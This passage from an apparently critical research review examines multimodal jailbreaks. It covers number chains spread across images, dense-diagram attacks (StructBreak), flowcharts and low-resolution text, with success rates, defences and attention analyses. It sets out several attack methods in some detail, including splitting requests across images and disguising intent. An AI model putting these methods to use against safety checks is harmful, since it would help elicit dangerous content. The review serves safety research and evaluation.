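The whole request gives a better clue. Even if none of the whole requests would have succeeded without distractors, the nine questions can have added at most 9 points on the 8B model. They added more than 25 when the request was in parts. The 4B model shows the same pattern, with at most 12 points for the whole request and about 18 for the parts. This suggests that the questions mainly made the parts harder to connect. (The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that refuses a plain request very firmly could lose some of its caution without answering any more often.)

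That is close to Chen, Xu and colleagues' account, in which the model fails to link parts scattered among irrelevant questions. Concealment and distraction are also hardest to tell apart here. Working out what three innocent-looking questions mean together takes some processing, and irrelevant questions could interfere with it. A model might then miss harm that it would have recognised with less to read, even though it would still refuse the same request stated openly. This claim is narrower than the distraction hypothesis because it applies only to disguised requests.

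Separate filters also missed most of these harmful inputs. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of them, and two versions of GuardReasoner-VL, a model built to detect harmful inputs, flagged at most 15%. As with the filters in the text-only experiments, competing work can't explain these misses, but clutter might. Running the filters on the three parts without the extra questions would have shown how much the splitting contributed to the misses.

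The success rate fell to between 12% and 20% when the model received the same material as plain text. The number of questions was the same, so either reading them from an image takes up capacity or the model refuses less reliably when text is in an image. Images of text don't weaken refusal in general, though the second explanation may hold for unfamiliar input. Across 16 models, Wang and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded less often when shown as images (40.6%) than when typed (50.7%), and most of the gap remained after they excluded responses to misread inputs.

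## A number chain to follow across images

Yang and colleagues let the model ignore their photographs. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DMN*, gave ten multimodal models a visual task that they had to carry out, and compared it with two simpler tasks. Theirs is the most direct test so far of whether a demanding visual task weakens refusal. (They are a different group from the one behind *Cognitive Overload*.)

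The ten models were GPT-4V, GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google; Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic; Qwen3-VL-plus from Alibaba; and Seed1.5-VL from ByteDance. They date from 2023 to 2025, so none is current.

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on the 500 harmful requests in SafeBench, which *FigStep* (2023) introduced. The requests cover ten topics, from malware to personal financial advice. Each was tried only once, which avoids the repeated attempts that inflated some of the text-only results. GPT-4 labelled each response safe or unsafe without seeing the request. Two other judges gave the full method average attack success rates of 87.9% and 83.8%, compared with 89.3% from GPT-4, but Xu and colleagues used only GPT-4 when comparing tasks.

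### How the chain works

The full method has three components. The first splits the harmful request across several images. The second adds invented case materials on the same topic, in words and pictures. The third is the auxiliary task, the number chain. An input has about 19 images on average, five of which are frames of the chain.

Each frame shows a digit and the position of the next frame to look at. Suppose a user uploads twelve images, seven of them holiday photographs and the other five these frames:

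| Position among the images | Digit shown | Next frame |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 9th image |
| 5 (start) | 7 | 11th image |
| 6 | 8 | none (end) |
| 9 | 4 | 6th image |
| 11 | 3 | 2nd image |

The chain starts at the fifth image, which shows a 7 and leads to the eleventh. That one shows a 3 and leads to the second, and so on, until the model has 7 3 0 4 8. A model that read the digits in the order of the images would write 0 7 8 4 3. To get the right answer, the model has to find the images with digits, keep track of their positions and follow the links, all of which is unrelated to the harmful request.

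### What the chain added

Xu and colleagues tested the method by adding one component at a time. They also tested versions padded with blank images to match the length of the full input. The rates below are averages over the ten models.

| Input | No blank images (%) | With blank images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Request as plain text | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Split request | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| Split request and case materials | 79.4 | 80.0 |
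| Split request, case materials and number chain | 89.3 | not needed |

The blank images made almost no difference, even when about 19 of them accompanied a plain request. Xu and colleagues also tested two earlier single-image methods, including the one from Yang and colleagues, and found that repeating the same image up to 20 times changed the success rates by less than 2 points. Like the weak effect of noise images in the earlier experiments, this suggests that extra image tokens do little by themselves.

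The fairest estimate of the chain's contribution is therefore the rise in success rate from 80.0% with blank images to 89.3% with the chain. This 9.3-point gain is substantial because it nearly halves the share of requests that fail, from 20.0% to 10.7%. But the method already succeeded on most requests without an auxiliary task, so distraction doesn't explain most of this jailbreak's success, even if it accounts for the entire gain.

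It may not explain the whole of the last step either. Unlike blank images, the chain frames contain text, come with instructions, and change what the model has to write. The 9.3 points measure the combined effect of these changes.

### Three tasks compared

To vary the difficulty, Xu and colleagues replaced the chain with two other tasks that also used five frames. In one, the model had to list the positions of blank frames. In the other, the frames showed cats or dogs, and the model had to list the positions of each animal. The researchers ranked the tasks by how many items the model had to extract from each frame.

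| Task | Items to extract per frame | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (five blank images) | 0 | 80.0 |
| Spot the blank frames | 1: position | 83.2 |
| Sort the cats and dogs | 2: position, animal | 86.9 |
| Follow the number chain | 3: position, digit, next position | 89.3 |

(The zero in the first row is an extension of their count, which starts at one.)

The success rate rises at every step, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The first step is the cleanest comparison in one respect, because both inputs contain five blank images and only one asks the model to do anything with them. Adding that request raised the success rate by 3.2 points.

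The later steps are probably the paper's best evidence for distraction, because all three tasks have short, harmless answers of about the same length (five positions, five positions in two groups, or five digits). A longer compliant opening is therefore unlikely to explain the chain's 6.1-point lead over the blank frames. In Dong and colleagues' text-only experiment, by contrast, a heavier load always came with a longer opening.

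But the pictures (blank frames, animal photographs or frames of text) changed along with the task, and the experiments with unrelated photographs showed that the content of pictures can matter even when the model isn't asked to do anything with them. Xu and colleagues didn't test the animal photographs or the chain frames without their tasks. A better comparison would use the same chain frames twice, asking for the digits once in image order and once in link order. That would vary the work of following the links while keeping the pictures and the length of the answer the same.

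Counting items is also a crude way to measure difficulty, and Xu and colleagues call their count a heuristic. They don't report how often the models got the chain right. Without an accuracy check like the one in Dong and colleagues' lookup experiment, we can't rule out that GPT-5 finds the chain no harder than spotting blank frames among 19 images. The chain was always five frames long, so there are no results for longer or shorter chains.

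### How much of the last gap could be chance

The gap between the animal task and the chain is only 2.4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent responses as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 500 requests and ten models, $n$ is 5,000. For 0.869 and 0.893, the standard error is about 0.65 points. The gap is 3.7 times the standard error, which would normally be enough to rule out chance.

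However, the 5,000 responses aren't independent, because each request went to all ten models and some requests are much easier to get answered than others. The full method's success rate ranged from 72.8% for health advice to 98.6% for malware. Ten responses to one request therefore provide less information than responses to ten different requests. When Miller allowed for related questions in three real benchmarks, the standard error of a model's score grew by a factor of 1.1 to 3. In the simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), it grew by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. In the extreme case, where the ten models always respond alike, each task would effectively have only 500 observations. The standard error would then be about 2 points, and a gap of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance.

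Because both tasks used the same 500 requests, however, some of the variation in the requests' difficulty cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question for this reason, but that requires results for individual requests, which Xu and colleagues don't give.

The shared models are probably a bigger problem. Ten models are a small sample, and a task that distracts one may not distract another, so testing more requests wouldn't show whether the gap holds for models in general.

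Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 51.6% in one comparison and 48.4% in another for what seems to be the same condition, the split request on its own. They don't explain the difference. If it reflects variation between runs, then repeating a test can change the result by 3.2 points, more than the 2.4 points that separate the animal task from the chain. The 6.1-point gap between the blank frames and the chain is less likely to be due to such variation.

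### What the attention measure shows

Xu and colleagues suggest that harder tasks distract the models more. To check this, they measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that was not among the ten. They took the attention weights in the last layer at the moment the model produces its first output token, and calculated

$$\text{task-frame share} = \frac{\text{attention to the task frames}}{\text{attention to all images}}$$

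The median share was highest for the number chain and lowest for the blank frames. The researchers conclude that complex tasks distract the model more easily.

The measure doesn't count attention to the harmful words separately. Suppose that 40% of the attention to images goes to the request, 40% to the case pictures and 20% to the task frames. If a harder task shifts 20 percentage points from the case pictures to the task frames, the measure doubles even though the request still gets 40%. The measure also leaves out attention to the text prompt.

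We would expect a rise even without distraction. The number-chain instructions ask for the digits first, so the first output token should normally be a digit read off a frame. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that the deeper layers of several multimodal models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, concentrate on the part of an image that contains the answer. A model about to write a digit should therefore attend to the frame that shows it. A blank frame has nothing to read, so a lower share for that task is unsurprising.

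The last layer also comes late in the process. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) traced how multimodal models decide whether a request is safe given a picture. They built pairs of inputs that differ in one word or one small part of the image, such as a green or red traffic light, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. They copied activations from one input into the other, layer by layer, to see where this changed the verdict. The information started in the changed word or part of the image, moved into the text that followed, and then reached the last input token, from which the model produces its answer. In three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, including the 7B model, it reached that token about 70% of the way through the layers.

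In their three main models, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also stopped the last input token from attending to any image token in any layer. At least 92% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. That is the attention that Xu and colleagues measured, and only in the last layer, so a shift in it probably says little about whether the model noticed harm. (A yes-or-no verdict on an everyday hazard is not the same as refusing a jailbreak, though, and the two may take different routes through a model.)

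Attention from the text after the image to the image itself did matter. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues blocked it, only 24% to 56% of the difference remained. In cases where a model saw a hazard but still called the situation safe, this text had paid less attention than usual to the hazardous part of the image. Strengthening its attention to the image tokens that pushed the model most towards calling the situation unsafe corrected 32 of 59 such cases. One plausible form of distraction is therefore that a busy input weakens the link between the harmful content and the text that follows. Measuring that link with and without the number chain would be a much better test than measuring the task frames' share.

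Images also have attention sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that some image tokens get high weights whatever the text is about, and that removing them has little effect on the model's performance. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no clear correlation between how much attention a head gives to an image and the head's importance to the answer. Xu and colleagues caution that an open model may not represent the closed ones. They also don't report whether the attack succeeded more often on inputs with a higher share.

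### Where the frames go

The full method places the chain frames at random positions among the other images. Xu and colleagues also tried putting all five chain frames at the end. The table shows both versions, along with their retest of Yang and colleagues' method.

| Model | Unrelated photographs (%) | Chain at random positions (%) | Chain at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 40.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
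| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 | 10.2 | 83.2 | 79.8 |
| o3 | 17.0 | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| o4-mini | 37.4 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.2 | 95.2 | 91.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.6 | 94.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-plus | 26.2 | 86.8 | 81.0 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.0 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Average | 30.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |

Moving the frames to the end lowered the average success rate by 4.1 points, although the model still had to extract the same three items from each frame. The number chain with frames at the end was slightly less effective than the animal task with frames at random positions (86.9%). So the position of the frames mattered at least as much as the choice between those two tasks.

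This could be an effect of load, since finding frames among other images is more work than finding them together at the end. But frames at random positions also interrupt the images that contain the request, which could make its words harder to connect. That would be concealment, or the narrower kind of distraction that affects only disguised requests. Xu and colleagues also don't say where they put the blank images in the comparison that gave 80.0%. If those were at the end, the fair comparison is with 85.2%, and the chain adds 5.2 points rather than 9.3.

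The effect of position varied widely between the ten models, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. It was 14.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.0 for o3, but close to zero for GPT-4V and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the gap between the animal task and the chain varied as much, the standard error of its average would be $4.6/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.5 points, and the 2.4-point average gap would not be clearly different from zero. The 6.1-point gap between the blank frames and the chain would still be about four standard errors from zero.

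### An answer that opens with digits

In the complete example that Xu and colleagues publish, GPT-5's answer opens with the chain's five digits and then goes straight to the harmful content. The version with blank images has no such compliant opening, so the opening could account for some of the chain's 9.3 points. Other experiments have tested the effect of openings more directly.

It would explain less of the difference between the three tasks if all of their answers came first, but Xu and colleagues don't say whether the answers to the blank-frame and animal tasks also had to come at the start. It would help to add a simple control that asks for the digits at the end of the answer, and another that has the model copy out a finished chain, as for Dong and colleagues' lookup task.

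### No test with a request in plain view

Xu and colleagues never combined the number chain with a plainly worded request. This would have been the most useful test, because the models answered only 7.3% of plain requests, leaving plenty of room for an increase. The rate should rise if the distraction hypothesis is right, but stay near 7% if the chain only helps to hide an already disguised request.

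The closest they came was to put the whole request in a single image. They did this with and without the other components.

| Components | Request in one image (%) | Request split across images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 34.6 | 48.4 |
| With case materials | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| With case materials and number chain | 81.5 | 89.3 |

The chain added 6.7 points when the request was in one image and 9.9 when it was split. Those gains equal about a quarter and about half, respectively, of the requests that had failed without the chain. The chain seems to help even without splitting, which favours distraction, but it helps more when the model has to assemble the request from pieces. That larger gain fits the narrower claim better, since following a chain could interfere with assembling the request.

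Even when the request appeared in a single image, the case materials were still there, and the text prompt presented the harmful answer as reasoning about a legal case. That framing could hide the intent even if the words were easy to read.

Splitting alone raised the success rate by 13.8 points, from 34.6% to 48.4%. A different way of splitting the request gave 46.7%, so the choice of method seems to matter little. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to concealment, because harmful intent is harder to detect when it is spread over several images. Splitting may also give the model some extra work, but it doesn't add a separate task.

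The largest unexplained difference is between the request as plain text (7.3%) and the whole request in one image (34.6%). Neither condition splits the request or adds an auxiliary task. Since Wang and colleagues found that images of text don't generally weaken refusal, the cause is probably the particular format of these images, perhaps because it is unfamiliar to the model.

### The older picture method on newer models

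In the retest, the success rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4V were close to those that Yang and colleagues had reported with different requests. The rate was only 10.2% on GPT-5 and 17.0% on o3. But o4-mini, which OpenAI released alongside o3, gave harmful answers to 37.4% of the requests, so release date alone doesn't explain the differences between models.

GPT-5 was far more vulnerable to the full number-chain method, at 83.2%. The chain is required work rather than clutter, but that may not explain the difference. The two methods also disguise the request differently, and only one includes case materials. Xu and colleagues give no separate result for GPT-5 without the chain, and across the ten models the average without it was already about 80%.

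### Defences

Xu and colleagues tested the full method against four existing defences. Three of them change the input, for example by adding a reminder to behave safely, and lowered the attack's average success rate from 89.3% to between 65.2% and 72.0%. The fourth, QwenGuard, is a separate model that screens images before the main model sees them. It lowered the rate only to 78.5%.

The reminder lowered the rate by 17 points even though the model still had to follow the whole chain. Some of the failures must therefore depend on how the model weighs safety against its other instructions, and not on a complete lack of capacity to notice harm. The distraction hypothesis could still explain the drop if the reminder directs more of a limited capacity towards safety.

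Xu and colleagues also built their own filter, in which GPT-5 first reads the whole input and replies only that it is safe or dangerous. This lowered the average attack success rate to 28.9%, stopping about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. To test how often the filter blocks harmless inputs, they ran it on the first 200 questions from the benchmark in *From Easy to Hard* (2025), which tests ordinary reasoning across several images. It blocked five of them (2.5%).

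GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 83.2% of the requests when it was the main model, but recognised most of the inputs as dangerous when it was used as a filter. Most of the inputs therefore contained evidence of harm that the model could detect, and its failure to refuse was not simply data-limited in Norman and Bobrow's sense. The distraction hypothesis predicts this difference, since the filter doesn't have to solve the chain or write a long answer.

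But the filter also had a large advantage unrelated to workload. Its instructions included a warning that harmful content might be spread over several images, along with directions to consider the images together and block borderline cases. Those instructions would help against concealment even if the chain had no effect. QwenGuard also had no chain to solve, and it stopped few of the attacks, though it is a much smaller model. Testing GPT-5 as the filter with an ordinary safety instruction would show how much of the improvement came from the warning and how much from having only one task.

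## Diagrams that must be parsed

StructBreak, a method from Luo and colleagues, makes the extra work part of reading the harmful request, whereas the number chain was unrelated to the request. It puts the request inside a dense diagram, usually of 30 to 50 nodes (labelled boxes) connected by edges (arrows). The text prompt only asks the model to analyse the diagram and answer the question it contains, so the model has to parse the diagram to find the question. Luo and colleagues argue that parsing so much structure leaves too little attention for safety, a failure they call structural cognitive overload.

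The experiments covered six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The main test used 100 requests from SafeBench, ten for each of its topics. Three of those topics are legal, financial and health advice, which may help explain why 28% of the requests succeeded without any disguise.

### Photographs as a control

StructBreak rewords the request as part of a professional or fictional scenario before drawing the diagram, so the reworded text is a better baseline than the original request. Luo and colleagues tested the reworded text as typed text, as an image of text, and as typed text with an unrelated photograph. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

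| Model | Reworded text | Same text as an image | Same text with a photograph | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 57 | 41 | 93 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38 | 43 | 37 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 38 | 42 | 28 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 29 | 37 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 77 | 78 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 70 | 66 | 95 |
| Average | 51.7 | 53.0 | 47.8 | 92.0 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the structure of the diagrams causes jailbreaks and that irrelevant pictures don't. The averages support this conclusion, but the effect of irrelevant pictures varied widely between models. The photographs lowered the success rate on GPT-5 from 38% to 28% and on Claude Sonnet 4 from 55% to 37%, but raised it on Qwen2.5-VL from 49% to 66%. GPT-5's fall is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The changes on Claude, Qwen and GPT-4o are each about 2.5 standard errors or more, so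 they probably aren't.

If irrelevant pictures used up capacity that a model needs for refusal, they should have raised the attack success rate on every model, or at least not lowered it. Whether the rate rises or falls seems to depend more on the model than on the picture. Showing the reworded text as an image also lowered the rate on Claude and raised it on Qwen.

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of split with blank images. They attached a white canvas to harmful requests and to harmless ones that sound risky, and tested 17 open models. Some models were tested both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect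 as the blank image (the correlation across settings was 0.97), but filler text of the same length mostly didn't.

In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly on both the harmful and the harmless requests, they rose on both or fell on both. Qwen3-VL-2B, for instance, refused 40% of the harmless requests without an image and 74% with a blank one. If images had weakened the models' ability to recognise harm, the models should have become worse at telling the two sets apart, but that clearly happened in only 8 of the 22 settings. An image therefore seems to shift a model's general willingness to refuse, largely regardless of how much there is to look at. This would be a simple explanation for Luo and colleagues' mixed photograph results, although the experiment included none of their six models.

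Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models and concluded instead that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of their harmful requests with no image and 90.9% with a harmless photograph. But half of the models refused more than 90% of the requests whatever the image, which left little room for an effect to show. An effect would be much easier to see with reworded requests that succeed about half the time.

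### Diagrams chosen because they worked

The diagrams had a success rate 39 points higher than the same text in an image, so reading words from a picture can't explain their success. But besides adding structure, the diagrams spread the request over many boxes, none of which need look harmful, and surround it with related material. The case materials in the number-chain experiments did something similar, and raised the success rate far more than the chain did.

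StructBreak also revises its diagrams by trial and error, testing each one on a model and using GPT-5 to judge the response. If the model refuses, StructBreak makes the diagram bigger and disguises some of its most sensitive words. Luo and colleagues describe this step as hiding the core intent. Load and concealment therefore increase together, so the main results can't separate their effects.

The reworded text went through no such search, so part of the gap between 51.7% and 92.0% comes from the selection of the diagrams. The three models that supplied the feedback (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) were also among the six targets. Their average success rate was 94.3%, compared with 89.7% for the other three, so the diagrams don't just exploit quirks of the models used to select them. But a search that keeps whatever gets past GPT-5 could easily favour diagrams that disguise the request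 well, and those would probably work on other models too.

The three attempts allowed for each input matter less here. If attempts were independent, success rates of 92% and 51.7% within three attempts would correspond to about 57% and 22% on a single try, which is still a large gap. Luo and colleagues also report that most of the diagrams' successes came on the first attempt. Errors by the judge, GPT-5, probably don't explain the gap either, since three researchers relabelled 300 responses by hand and agreed with it on 99.7% of them.

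### From forty nodes to five

If parsing causes the failure, a simpler diagram should be less effective. Luo and colleagues pruned the diagrams for 50 of the requests to at most 20 nodes and then to at most 10. For diagrams of at most 5 nodes, they used only 30 requests, which they picked by hand because the pruned diagrams still conveyed the harmful intent.

| Nodes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Average |
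|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 | 96 | 92 | 98 | 80 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Up to 20 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Up to 10 | 94 | 90 | 84 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| Up to 5 | 47 | 47 | 24 | 50 | 50 | 53 | 45 |

Removing three quarters of the nodes hardly changed the average. On four of the models, the rate fell by 4 points or less. This isn't strong evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because a rate of 93% with 10 nodes leaves almost no room for a larger diagram to raise it. GPT-5 shows a graded effect: its rate fell by 14 points at 10 nodes, or 7 requests out of 50.

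By contrast, the attack's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 rose by 20 points when the diagram shrank to 10 nodes. Luo and colleagues suggest that removing side branches made the harmful core stand out. If so, Claude answered more often when the harm was easier to see, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the visual task crowded out the safety check. A more likely explanation is that the larger diagrams made Claude worse at the harmful task without weakening its safety check. In the hand-checked sample, 20% of Claude's responses failed as jailbreaks, but the researchers found no explicit refusals among them.

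The collapse at 5 nodes is the best evidence that the attack needs a minimum level of complexity. It also counts against the simplest version of the unfamiliar-input explanation. If the diagram format alone defeated refusal, the 5-node version should still have worked, but its average of 45% is close to the 51.7% for reworded text with no diagram.

But concealment could also explain the collapse. A diagram with forty boxes can scatter the intent, while one with only five has to state it fairly openly to convey all of it. The hand-picking adds to this problem because it kept only the requests whose intent survived the pruning. As a result, the last row of the table covers different requests from the other three, which may account for some of the fall.

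*FC-Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found no such minimum in older models. It put harmful requests into simple flowcharts and varied the number of steps. The table gives success rates on 50 requests for four models from 2024, with one vertical flowchart per request.

| Input | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) | LLaVA-NeXT (%) | Qwen2-VL (%) | InternVL-2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and all steps as typed text | 36 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
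| Flowchart with one step | 70 | 42 | 72 | 62 |
| Flowchart with all steps | 80 | 76 | 88 | 68 |

A flowchart with one step has almost nothing to follow, yet it succeeded far more often than the typed text, which contained more harmful detail. On average, moving from text to a one-step flowchart added 47 points, and the remaining steps added about 16. Even those 16 points aren't a clean effect of load, because each extra step also gives the model more material to build on. Format clearly mattered more than structure for these models. (The attack mostly failed on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every length, so it can't show much about them.)

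Luo and colleagues also varied the appearance of their diagrams. Different colours and backgrounds changed the success rate by at most 6 points, but very low resolution cut it by 44 to 68 points. They take this drop as a sign that parsing is essential to the attack. The drop would be expected under any explanation, though, because a model can't find the request if it can't read the labels.

### A threshold for load

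To put a number on complexity, Luo and colleagues defined a load index from the number of edges, $|E|$, and the number of nodes, $|V|$:

$$C = |E| \times \log_2 |V|$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out one node, so the index is roughly the number of bits needed to specify where every arrow leads. A diagram with 10 nodes and 12 edges has an index of about 40 ($12 \times 3.32$), and one with 40 nodes and 50 edges has an index of about 266 ($50 \times 5.32$).

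Luo and colleagues then grouped GPT-5's results by index. The success rate was 43% for diagrams with an index below 20, 58% between 20 and 40, and 95% between 40 and 60. Above 60 it stayed between 94% and 96%, even for diagrams over 200. They place the threshold for a collapse in safety at about 40.

The ten-node diagram in the example is at the threshold, and the forty-node diagram is nearly seven times above it. So most of the complexity in a typical StructBreak diagram has no measurable effect on GPT-5.

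The threshold also adds little to the pruning results. Connecting $|V|$ nodes takes at least $|V| - 1$ edges, so a connected diagram with an index below 20 can have at most 7 nodes, and one below 40 can have at most 12. The low ranges therefore contain the heavily pruned diagrams, which also hide the request least. Node count alone would probably show a similar jump.

The index depends on arrows as well as boxes, so a better experiment could vary only the arrows. Twelve boxes with 11 arrows have an index of 39, and the same boxes with 33 arrows have an index of 118. Both diagrams would contain the same words, so they would hide the intent about equally well. If the success rate rose with the number of arrows, the rise would be hard to explain by concealment. Luo and colleagues didn't vary the arrows separately.

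### Inside two smaller models

Luo and colleagues looked for the mechanism in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision, by measuring attention as each model produced its first output token. With a StructBreak diagram, the system prompt's share of attention was close to zero in nearly every layer. In Qwen's early layers, the image got about six times as much attention as the system prompt. Attention entropy was low in the early layers and rose later. They conclude that parsing the diagram leaves too little attention for the safety rules.

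An early peak in attention to the image isn't specific to diagrams. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that attention to image tokens in 80 ordinary photographs was also high in the first few layers and then fell sharply. A diagram big enough to show 40 legible labels may also take up many tokens, which tends to lower every other token's share of attention, however hard the diagram is to parse.

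Attention sinks also make the system prompt's share of attention a poor measure of attention to safety. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) found that system prompts attract most of the attention in multimodal models even though they carry the least meaning. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that a single text token receives about half of the attention from the question in InternVL3-8B, whose language model belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family.

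Zhang, Martin and colleagues also showed that such attention can shift with little effect. When they stopped image tokens from acting as sinks in four models, the text sink's share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, but accuracy on visual questions changed by at most three points. They didn't test refusals, which a shift of that size might affect more. Still, a model can refuse even when its system prompt contains no safety rules.

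Luo and colleagues also compared activations using t-SNE, which places similar activations close together on a flat map. Harmful text, whether typed or in images, formed one cluster, and StructBreak inputs formed another. The activations for StructBreak inputs also had almost no component along the refusal direction, whereas those for harmful text had a large one.

Unfamiliar input would explain both results at least as well as overload would. An input unlike anything in safety training should have unusual activations, and Luo and colleagues describe the separate cluster as a region that safety training covers weakly. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found a similar separation with much simpler inputs in two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Requests with images formed a separate group from text-only requests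 whether or not they were harmful, and even a blank image, which contains nothing to parse, pushed activations towards the side associated with safe requests. The presence of an image can't be the whole explanation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though, because its activations for images of harmful text grouped with those for the typed text.

The weak refusal signal is also consistent with concealment, and a single direction may miss much of how a model represents harm. Li and colleagues needed only about five directions to capture how the models they studied, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, represent harm in text, but at least 50 for harm in images. A near-zero value along one direction therefore doesn't show that the model failed to register the harm in a diagram.

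If harmless diagrams produced the same low attention to the system prompt and the same separate cluster, those patterns would be signs of the diagram format rather than a failing safety check. Luo and colleagues list harmless diagrams among their controls but don't discuss a separate result for them. They mention a region of the map that harmless inputs share, but don't say whether it includes the diagrams. If it does, format alone can't explain the separate cluster. Even then, the content of a StructBreak diagram is disguised as well as harmful, so overload would not be the only possible explanation.

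### Lower success on the smaller models

The attack worked much less well on the two models whose internals Luo and colleagues examined, succeeding 57% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 16% on Llama 3.2 11B Vision. They propose that smaller models can't parse the diagram deeply enough to become overloaded, and so fall back on their safety training.

That is hard to reconcile with the internal measurements. Llama showed the same pattern as Qwen, with little attention to the system prompt, a separate cluster and almost no refusal signal, yet 84% of the attacks on it failed. Luo and colleagues don't report how many of those failures were refusals. If Llama refused the requests, the pattern doesn't prevent refusal, so it can't be the mechanism of the jailbreak. If Llama didn't understand the diagrams, the attack's low success rate reflects poor diagram reading rather than safety.

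Model size is also a poor predictor of the rate. Llama is the larger of the two and had by far the lower rate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 72B version (57% against 95%) are a fairer comparison because they belong to the same family, but the 72B model helped supply feedback on the diagrams.

The theory also gives conflicting predictions about model size. A simple limit on capacity would suggest that smaller models become overloaded sooner, but Luo and colleagues predict the reverse, because a model must be able to parse a diagram before parsing can crowd out its safety checks. Both could be true at different levels of difficulty, with attacks succeeding most often when a model can only just parse the diagram. Checking this would require measuring how well each model understood the diagrams, separately from whether it gave a harmful answer.

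### Asking for the intent first

Luo and colleagues tried one defence, a system prompt that tells the model to summarise the request in the image, judge whether it is safe, and only then answer. On 20 requests, the attack's average success rate fell from about 92% to 77%.

| Model | Without the prompt (%) | With the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 70 |
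| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100 | 95 |

Each request is worth 5 points, so the changes on Gemini and Qwen are one request each. Across all six models, the prompt stopped 18 of the 110 attacks that had succeeded without it.

Luo and colleagues say the safety instruction has limited effect because parsing crowds it out. But the 25-point falls on GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggest that those models still used the system prompt while they parsed the diagram. The prompt also asks for a summary before the safety judgement, so much of the parsing should be done by then. If overload were the main problem, summarizing first might have helped more than it did. It would not help a model that takes the disguise at face value, because the model would write an innocent summary and then judge it safe.

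Warnings worked much better against the simpler flowcharts. In tests by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, a fixed defensive prompt cut the average share of requests answered across seven models from 58.6% to 6.9%. They counted a request as answered if any of three flowchart layouts succeeded. The defensive prompt also made the models worse at ordinary visual questions. InternVL-2.5's score on one benchmark fell from 53.1 to 31.9, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 64.8 to 62.8. The prompts and models differ too much for a direct comparison with StructBreak, but most of the models could evidently refuse a request in a flowchart when prompted to look for harm.

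## Hard-to-read text, and a separate step for the safety check

StructBreak's diagrams made the model look for the request among dozens of boxes. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) instead made the words hard to read by showing each request as a low-resolution image. They propose that deciphering the text uses up resources the model needs for its safety check. The problem could arise without an attacker, because some developers now convert long documents into images of text to save tokens, and lower resolutions save more.

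### Nine resolutions

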